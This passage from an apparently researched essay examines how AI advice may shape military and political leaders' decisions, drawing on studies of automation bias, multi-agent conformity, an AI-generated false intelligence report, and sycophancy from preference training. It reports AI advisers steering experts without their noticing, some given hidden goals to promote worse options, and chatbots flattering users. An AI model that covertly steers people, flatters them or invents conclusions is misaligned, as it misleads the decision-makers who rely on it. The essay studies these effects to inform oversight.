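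Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, and about 80% of the responses compared time to a river. The unusual comparisons came mostly from responses that offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared in a response that offered only one. In a separate test, changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Metaphors are very different from military options, but a staff officer who asks a model for one recommendation is probably more likely to get the obvious one than an officer who asks for six.

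Correlated errors also don't necessarily make a panel of models worse than a panel of people. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which 12 models answered 31 yes-or-no forecasting questions from a live tournament. The median of their forecasts was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 human forecasters. Thirty-one questions are too few to rule out a sizeable difference, but the result is a reason not to judge AI advice against a standard of perfect independence. Human advisers don't meet that standard either, since generals and ministers often went to the same schools and they read the same cables.

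*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the concern that if many decision-makers consult the same few models before forming a view, the number of separate judgements falls from the number of people towards the number of models. This happens only to the extent that people adopt the models' advice, but analysts in at least one trial did follow an AI agent's leaning.

### AI agents that follow the majority

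In some staff systems, several AI agents draft, check and revise one another's work, so they can reach agreement before any person reads the result.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents that all ran the same model. Each agent supported one of two opinions. At every step the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it the current opinions of all the others and asked which opinion it supported. They did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and found that one formula described almost all the results. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

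½ [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (everyone supports the second opinion) to +1 (everyone supports the first). The number *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures its own leaning. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and +1. With made-up values of *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 8% of the time if nine in ten of the others support the second.

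A group can therefore get stuck on a view that its members would not have reached from an even start. With Google's Gemma 3 27B and one pair of opinions about gender, groups that started evenly divided always settled on the same side. When 45 of the 50 agents started on the other side, nearly every group stayed on that side. In another run, the researchers added 35 agents whose opinion was fixed. The group adopted that opinion and kept it after the researchers removed those agents.

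This did not happen with every opinion. With the same model, groups always ended up favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the initial split. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups could get stuck on about 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT.

If planning agents behave like this, the first few drafts could decide what the whole system recommends, and a staff officer would see unanimous advice based on little independent judgment. This inference calls for caution because the agents in the simulation saw only how many others held each opinion, without any arguments or evidence, and the topics were mostly political and social positions. Following the majority is also sensible when the others have extra information, which they did not have in the simulation. A team that collects each agent's view before showing it the others' views would avoid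 much of the problem.

### The Chinese ship

The clearest reported case of an AI error gaining authority as it moved up a military hierarchy comes from the 2026 war with Iran. That spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to a September CNN investigation, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

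According to Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the claim began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo was nuclear components. With AI help a second time, the analyst wrote up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the analyst had not noticed the error and that commanders treated the report as accurate.

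The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were planning to board it, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and halted the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

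All of this comes from four people whom CNN did not name. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times reported that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, gave no immediate comment. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for the inspectors general to investigate. But IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

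Even if the accounts are correct in every detail, they describe an error in a report. None of them describes a leader facing unanimous advisers, or even a decision that reached the White House. The case bears on consensus advice because everyone who favoured the interception seems to have relied on one document. A chatbot that draws on public and secret material can make a single guess look like agreement between two kinds of evidence. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because readers tend to question a rough note from one analyst, but a report in the usual format looks as if someone has already questioned it.

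People found the error by going back to the original material, as intelligence officers are supposed to do. It's hard to know how reassuring that is, because CNN's sources said, according to The Maritime Executive, that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching them. Nobody has published a count of AI-assisted reports or of the errors in them, so the episode does not show whether AI makes intelligence less reliable overall.

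### Minority views that summaries drop

AI can also make a consensus look firmer than it is by leaving out objections. American intelligence estimates can include notes of dissent from individual agencies, but a leader who reads only a summary may never see them. If a briefing is shortened four times, and each round has an 80% chance of keeping a given objection, that objection has about a 41% chance of reaching the leader (0.8⁴).

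That would be true of human editors too, but ministries that share a tool are more likely to all miss the same objection. If five ministries each summarise the evidence independently, and each has a one-in-five chance of dropping the objection, all five will drop it in about one case in 3,000. If they all use one summary from a model with the same error rate, all five will miss it in one case in five. Separate summaries make the objection more likely to reach at least one ministry, even if none of the summarisers is especially careful.

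Some evidence from scientific summaries suggests that language models drop qualifications. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. The odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. The models tested are now old, and dropping a qualification about a medical trial differs from dropping a dissent about an enemy's intentions, but both errors make a finding look more settled than it is.

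Organisations lose minority views even without AI, and a strike in the Iran war is one example. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at a site in the city of Minab that the military had classified as an Iranian naval facility but that had become an elementary school. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst flagged the changes in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. In February 2026 an attack on the school killed an estimated 120 children.

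Accounts of AI's part in this disaster conflict. The three senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes former officials and others blaming the human analysts who built the target lists. The article argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than the analysts could.

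That argument is also the best reply to the worry about summaries. A model can search all of a large archive for evidence against the favoured plan, while a person who reads for two hours will miss most of it. A model could have found the 2019 warning about the school. But someone has to give it access to the right database and ask it for contrary evidence, instead of only requesting a two-page summary.

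### Less time to doubt

Checking for a shared source or a lost objection takes time, and AI is speeding up military decisions. One interviewee estimated in Fortune (2026) that up to six months could pass between collecting intelligence and carrying out a bombing mission in the Second World War and the Vietnam War, and said that AI has greatly shortened that interval. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, by Lyngaas, reports that AI tools in the Iran war sifted data and flagged possible targets far faster than any person could. The Decoder reports that an AI-assisted system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

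Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or about one every four minutes. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for mistaken strikes and civilian deaths, but the pace does not prove them right, because many people work on targets at once and analysts prepare long lists before a war begins.

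Choosing targets also differs from deciding whether to go to war. A head of government rarely makes the second kind of decision and can often insist on more time, though fast staff work leads people to expect a quick answer. A president who runs out of time will probably take the consensus plan, because it is usually the only finished one.

The earlier calculation also gives a rough value for waiting. With the same 50% suspicion of a shared source and *A* nine times *B*, a president who does the sums will overrule the advisers, at an expected loss of 0.74*B*. If an aide could first establish whether the five share a source, the expected loss would fall to 0.62*B*, because the president could safely follow them whenever they turned out to be independent. The check is worth making if the harm from the delay is smaller than the difference, about an eighth of *B*. For a president who would otherwise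 have assumed independence and ordered the strike, the same check is worth about 1.7*B*.

Faster staff work can also help those who doubt the consensus, if the leader spends the time saved tracing the sources of a claim. That depends on the adversary's timetable and the leader's willingness to slow down. Time pressure may also weaken a consensus in some crises, because advisers who have not conferred are less likely to have talked each other into the same view.

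### The blame for refusing a machine

A leader with good reason to doubt a plan and enough time to challenge it may still hesitate to reject it, because a record that an AI system had ranked it first would look bad at an inquiry. The best evidence on how people judge decisions to reject AI advice comes from medicine.

Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran an online experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults, who stood in for jurors. Each read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then judged the physician's liability. When the AI had recommended standard care, they judged physicians who accepted the advice more leniently than those who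 rejected it. Physicians who rejected a recommendation for nonstandard care and gave standard care instead got no similar protection.

Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues (2025) found a related result in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Their participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the story involved no AI, compared with about 73% when an AI system had detected the bleed. Telling participants how often the system raised false alarms reduced this effect.

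These experiments carry over to heads of government only in part. The basic psychology may well be the same, because in both settings people know that harm followed a warning, which makes the warning look more obvious than it did at the time. But jurors compare a physician with an accepted standard of care, and no such standard exists for deciding whether to bomb missile launchers. Presidents answer to voters, parties and legislatures, many of whom made up their minds about the president long before the crisis. Much of the record may also stay secret for decades. Both studies measured how outsiders assign blame. The mechanism also requires decision-makers to expect that blame and defer to the machine because of it, and neither study tested whether they do.

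Research on public opinion comes closer to the situation leaders face, but it doesn't cover AI advice. James Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, found that Americans became less willing to support military action when they learned that senior officers opposed it. Defying the generals can therefore already hurt a leader politically. It is unknown whether an AI ranking would add to that harm. Voters who distrust AI might even admire a president who ignored its ranking.

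Tobia and colleagues' results also suggest how AI could make overruling safer. Physicians who followed an AI system's unusual recommendation did not clearly fare worse than those who rejected it in favour of standard care. If that holds for leaders, an AI recommendation that differed from the advisers' would give a president some cover for disagreeing with them.

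## Do officers, officials and experts defer to AI advice?

In experiments, civilians, cadets and professional analysts tended to follow an AI system's advice fairly sparingly when they could check it for themselves, but most of the time on judgement calls, where they had nothing to check it against.

### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked a thousand adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones with help from an AI system or a human analyst.

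Participants first learned three features that separate the two kinds of aircraft (wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape) and practised on five images with feedback. In each of ten test rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to classify a partly obscured aircraft. They then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The experiment randomised whether the recommendation was right, whether it came from an AI system or a person, and whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. In some rounds, participants received no recommendation.

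Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overrate both the technology and their own understanding of it, and people who know a lot to have learned where it fails. The results broadly fit these predictions. Participants with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most.

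The evidence for the reassuring end of that curve is weaker than it looks, because factual knowledge made up only one-fifth of the background score and just 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. A high score therefore mostly reflected exposure to AI. If the pattern carries over to leaders, those most at risk of deferring to AI have used a chatbot enough to be impressed by it but too little to have noticed its mistakes.

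Sorting aircraft is a job for junior personnel. A later experiment suggests that soldiers do it differently from civilians, which Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

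| Share of cases | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was supposedly well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the civilians. (The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, with no explanation for the difference, but the gap between the groups is similar.) It made no significant difference to the cadets whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst. How thoroughly the adviser had been tested did influence them, though it hardly affected the civilians.

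The last row of the table understates how often people followed wrong advice, because the AI system's advice was right in about half of those rounds. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for background and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was sensible given what the cadets knew. But the adviser's description had no connection with whether its advice was right, since both were random. The cadets were trusting a label that anyone who writes a briefing could attach. In the hypothetical crisis, a cover-page statement that the planning system had passed extensive tests might sway a careful president more than a careless one.

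The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds, against 45.1% for civilians, and treats this as algorithm aversion, but the figure is probably much weaker evidence of aversion than it appears. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in roughly 258 of them. The study counts 229 rejections, which would mean cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. That seems unlikely, since they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly without help. More likely, the count includes everyone who already had the right answer and kept it. The experiment therefore tells us little about unfair distrust of AI, though it is good evidence about following wrong advice.

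The results call for caution for other reasons too. The civilian answers date from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025, by which time far more people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task had not changed and that most people still know little about AI. The civilians scored 52% during practice on a question with two possible answers, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets' results may reflect their training or the kind of person who gets into West Point. Cadets of 22 are also many years from senior leadership. They had a guide to the wing shapes beside them, and no one's career depended on their answer.

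### When the machine is right

Distrust of automated advice can do as much harm as trust in it. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the disaster as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

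The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a more complicated account. The Aegis system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but did not identify it as an airliner. Members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship and transmitting a military code, although at least one officer called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain had a few minutes to decide, and he acted on what most of the people around him believed.

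The mistaken consensus on the Vincennes was therefore a human one, and the ship's computer held evidence against it. If the computer had shown the captain the recorded altitude in plain words, he might have had a reason to doubt his crew. The chance of such a correction is a large part of the optimistic case for AI advice in a crisis, and a leader who dismisses machine output on principle gives up that chance.

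People who work in national security may be especially inclined to dismiss AI advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to a numerical estimate when they believed it came from an algorithm. Professionals who worked on national security for the US government relied on algorithmic advice less than the lay participants, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The experiment predates chatbots, whose fluent explanations may be harder to dismiss than a bare number.

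### Officials who override a score

Some public agencies have used algorithmic scores for years, and their records show when officials followed the scores. These records provide evidence that laboratory studies can't, of how people act when they are personally responsible for a real decision.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A statistical tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. The staff did not know which scores were wrong, so the fault created a natural experiment. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what those scores should have been in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

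The tool changed what the staff decided, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They could recognize a score that made no sense because they had also listened to the caller and could look up the family's records. The president in the hypothetical crisis has no comparable information, since the briefing and all five advisers draw on the same AI summary.

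Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic recent events.

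Most of these judges resemble the hypothetical leader in the second section who overruled ten recommendations at random. They had the authority to refuse advice and used it freely, but few could tell when the advice was wrong. It is hard to know whether a given head of government is more like the bail judges or the hotline staff, partly because both groups make hundreds of similar decisions, while a leader may face one missile crisis.

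### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Strategic advice consists mostly of judgement calls, whose outcomes are harder to estimate than those of bail decisions. The most direct evidence on such calls comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) starts from the common assumption that AI agents write the code and run the numbers while experts still make the decisions that matter.

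In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each did the same analysis for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises a voluntary advisory service for its members. The board wants to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it, and has set a threshold of roughly a 3–4% gain in productivity. The analysts worked on the cooperative's data for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, then submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

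The job contained five decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
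| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Close the service | Extend it |

For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, leave the data unaltered and give way if the data clearly favoured the other option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. The coin flip made it possible to distinguish the agent's influence from agreement that may arise because an AI system is right. The agent argued for each option about half the time, so only its influence could make the analysts' choices line up with the coin.

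On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

Many of the analysts probably had no opinion to abandon. KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent revealed its preference before the analyst took a position, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But having an opinion only partly protected analysts from being swayed. Those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

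The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend closing or extending the service when the agent favoured that option. If the agent had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time (*p* = 0.069), which is above the conventional 5% threshold. With only 50 analysts, the result is compatible with no effect and also with one twice the size. The trial found similarly uncertain evidence (23 percentage points, *p* = 0.110) that the agent's preference led some analysts to recommend an option their own estimate did not support.

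Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None of them suspected that someone had assigned its preferences, and those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else.

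Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. A persuaded expert has no particular duty to credit the source of a good argument. The troubling result is that analysts randomly given the opposite argument found it just as good, so the arguments can't have helped them much in telling the better choice from the worse.

Both options were defensible and no one followed bad advice, so it would be wrong to call this automation bias. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also reports large benefits from working with the agent. Of the analyses done without AI, 55% had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Anthropic sells the agent, so a sceptic might discount these benefits more than the evidence that it influenced experts' choices. But the two findings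 are consistent, because people have little reason to question an assistant's choice between defensible options when its work is nearly always competent.

The trial has limits. It used one task and synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistics but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. They also instructed the agent to take sides, which an ordinary agent would not be told to do. But even without any instructions, the agent settled on the same five options in 91% of test runs.

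The trial compared one AI preference with another, not an AI agent with a person, so a persuasive human colleague might have swayed the analysts just as much. People who speak first in meetings have long had this advantage. West Point cadets responded about equally to human and AI advice. AI advice may differ from human advice more in how many people defer to the same source than in how strongly each person defers.

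Suppose analysts in five ministries face a judgement call between two options, and each is equally likely to choose either. Working independently, all five would agree about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). If each consulted an AI agent, and the agents all favoured the same option, analysts who followed the advice 86% of the time would all agree about 47% of the time (0.86⁵ + 0.14⁵). The leader would see unanimity nearly eight times as often because the agents share a preference. A reviewer looking for mistakes would not detect this, because no ministry would have made one.

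### Choices made before the last one

The agent's weak effect on the final recommendation looks reassuring at first, because the human still made the decision that mattered and the agent influenced only some technical steps.

A hypothetical version of the farm data shows why this isn't very reassuring. Suppose the advisory service raises yield per hectare by 6% but yield per unit of operating cost by only 2%, because farms that take the advice also spend more. The board wants a gain of 3–4%. An analyst who measures yield per hectare will recommend extending the service, while one who measures yield per unit of cost will recommend closing it. Both apply the board's rule correctly and make the final decision freely. But if the agent chose the measure, it also determined the recommendation, even though it never made one itself.

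Something like this seems to have happened in the trial. The agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The analysis was exploratory and the sample small, so the exact figure is not reliable. But the case for this mechanism hardly depends on the statistics, because the method determines the estimate, which mostly determines the recommendation.

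In the hypothetical crisis, someone has to make similar choices before the president decides. They must choose whether success means destroying the launchers or removing the threat, whether to compare this week's troop movements with last month's or with last year's exercises, and which reports are reliable enough to include. They must also choose how much weight the ranking gives to the risk of war, and in the first section's example, changing that weight reversed the ranking. There are reasonable arguments on both sides of each choice, but a staff officer who goes along with an AI system on all of them can honestly brief the president that the strike looks clearly best.

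The president can still formally refuse the advice as easily as before, but has lost most of what he or she would need to justify refusing. The chosen measure makes the alternatives look weak, and the evidence seems to point one way because earlier choices removed the evidence that pointed the other. This affects two of the four requirements for overruling advisers: a visible alternative and a reason to doubt.

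Questioning the staff may not reveal the choices either. If asked why a briefing compares this week with last month, the officer who wrote it will probably give a good reason and sincerely present it as their own judgement. If officers resemble the analysts in the trial, that reason may well have come from the AI system, which they will rarely mention.

The effect on the last step could also be larger for a leader than it was for the analysts. The cooperative's board had supplied a numerical threshold, which left fairly little room for persuasion once the analysts had made their estimate. A leader deciding whether to bomb a neighbouring country has no such threshold. But the effect could also be smaller, because a leader has advisers, a party and decades of opinions about war and peace, whereas the analysts had probably never thought about the cooperative before.

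Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment, published in September 2026, on 233 people making everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Unlike Anthropic's agent, which argued honestly, some of the AI advisers were given a hidden goal by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues of promoting a worse option. Those advisers raised the odds that participants would prefer it by roughly five to eight times, yet between 76% and 87% of the people who used them called them helpful. The participants were not experts and the stakes were low, but the result suggests that a leader's satisfaction with an AI adviser should not be treated as evidence that the advice was good.

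### Does expertise help?

Expertise seems to protect people from wrong advice when they can recognise the error. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, accepting that they would finish less.

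In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, none of research experience, education or self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网. The two results are compatible, because an expert can spot an invalid solution but can't use knowledge of statistics to find an error in a choice between two valid ones.

Older research also suggests that experts may not notice when something has swayed them. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued the same properties after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the agents as strongly as the students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the features of the house. Requarth also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled became worse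 at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid.

AI literacy is not a simple remedy. In another study that Requarth cites, people used ChatGPT to answer law-school admission questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately. This seems to conflict with Horowitz and Kahn's curve, in which the best-informed people rely on AI about as much as they should. But both studies may be right, because judging your own performance and deciding when to take advice are different skills.

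### Executives and senior officers

Cadets and analysts work for decision-makers. Evidence on people who make the decisions is scarcer and weaker.

José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders ran an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives, reported in the Harvard Business Review as *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025). The participants looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent share price. Each then privately forecast the price one month ahead (Çelebi, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, 2025). Half then questioned ChatGPT, the other half discussed the share with colleagues, and everyone made a second forecast.

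The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their second forecasts were less accurate than their first. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's detailed, authoritative answers may have made the executives overconfident.

The experiment can't support the conclusion that leaders should talk to people instead of chatbots, because every participant forecast only Nvidia's share price, one month ahead. If the shares had risen fast enough over the forecast periods, the optimists would have been more accurate and the main finding would have been reversed. The finding about confidence is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what the market did. It matters here because a leader who has just become surer of a view has less reason to look for doubts about it. The experiment also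 used a model that newer ones have since surpassed, and it had no group that reconsidered their forecasts without consulting anyone.

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025). Students there are mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents, from whom the services pick many of their future generals and admirals. Lushenko showed them descriptions of imaginary AI systems for strategic decision-making, varied the features at random and asked how much they would trust each one. Their trust depended on a particular combination of technical features, intended use and oversight.

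Kahn and colleagues read Lushenko's research, which includes a survey of cadets conducted with Robert Sparrow, as showing that some military groups trust AI in principle but are conservative about how to use and supervise it. Civilians make a similar distinction. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people a choice of AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. Participants refused all the advisers in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

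People's attitudes to AI don't reliably predict whether they will follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that general trust in AI made a difference among their 9,000 participants. But in the West Point comparison, beliefs about AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, and in Anthropic's trial, distrust of AI gave no reliable protection. An officer who sincerely insists on human control of every decision could still accept an AI system's framing of the problem, because accepting a framing doesn't feel like giving up control.

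### How close is any of this to a president?

A head of government in a crisis decides alone, under time pressure, on a question with no agreed answer, and lives with the consequences. No study here comes close to matching all four conditions. The order below favours studies that observed what people did over those that asked what they would do, and studies of judgement calls over those of tasks with a right answer.

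| Rank | Evidence | What resembles a leader's position | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic's trial | Experts make judgement calls outside their own field | Closer to staff work than to a leader's choice, and nothing at stake |
| 2 | Bail judges and hotline staff | Officials with real authority override advice, with serious consequences | Routine decisions, and a score instead of an argument |
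| 3 | Executives' forecasts | Senior people revise a view under uncertainty | One share price, and no decision to make |
| 4 | War college officers | The right profession and the right subject | Stated trust, not behaviour |
| 5 | West Point cadets | A military task with seconds to decide | A right answer that cadets could check |
| 6 | The nine-country survey | The same military task | Members of the public |

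Anthropic's trial ranks first here because leaders depend on staff who make judgement calls all day, and the staff's deference affects a leader whether or not the leader also defers. Someone who thinks that responsibility changes how people treat advice could reasonably put the bail judges first instead, who readily overrode the algorithm, though mostly badly. The Vincennes comes closer than any of these studies to the pressure and stakes a leader faces, but it is a single case, and the ship's computer offered data rather than a recommendation.

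The six studies also didn't test consensus advice. Participants faced an AI system, a score, an analyst or a group of colleagues, but never several human advisers who had agreed on a course with an AI system's support. We therefore can't infer from an 86% rate of agreement with one agent how often a president would give in to five advisers and an AI system. The rate could be higher because the advisers add their authority, or lower because unanimous advice makes some leaders suspicious in a way that a helpful assistant does not.

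## Could AI make leaders overrule their advisers more often?

Consulting an AI adviser privately could also help a leader overrule the staff. In the hypothetical crisis, the president could spend five of the forty minutes telling a chatbot that the generals want to bomb the launchers and that the plan feels reckless. Within seconds, the chatbot could produce a page of reasons to wait and a plan for waiting. The president would then face the five advisers with arguments and an alternative, and would feel less alone in disagreeing with them.

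The chatbot's reasons to wait are independent grounds for overruling the advisers only if it would also have given them to a president who favored the strike. If it would have told that president the strike was sound, it is just agreeing with whatever hunch a president brings to it, and the president has learned nothing about the launchers.

### How models learn to agree

Companies train chatbots partly by having people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the company then trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people like hearing that they are right, answers that agree with them score higher. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed thousands of such comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was among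 the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

A small preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. In the usual scoring model, that corresponds to a score gap *d* of about 0.24, because 1 / (1 + e^(−0.24)) is 0.56. Training carried to its theoretical end point then changes the odds of an agreeable answer as follows:

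odds after training = odds before training × e^(*d*/*β*)

The parameter *β* measures how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. With *β* at 0.1, the odds that the chatbot agrees rise about elevenfold, so one that used to agree half the time would agree about 92% of the time.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) found that large models tended to repeat a user's stated views even before any training on ratings. But ratings can make the problem much worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

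A leader's wording can also make a model more likely to agree. Sharma and colleagues found that some models became much less accurate when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions, and more still when users sounded certain. A president who writes "I am convinced the neighbour is bluffing" is therefore likely to get more agreement than one who asks what the troop movements mean.

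Developers can reduce sycophancy. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to under 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for its predecessor. Most of the experiments below used models from 2025 or earlier, so they may overstate how readily the best current models agree with users.

### What agreement does to people

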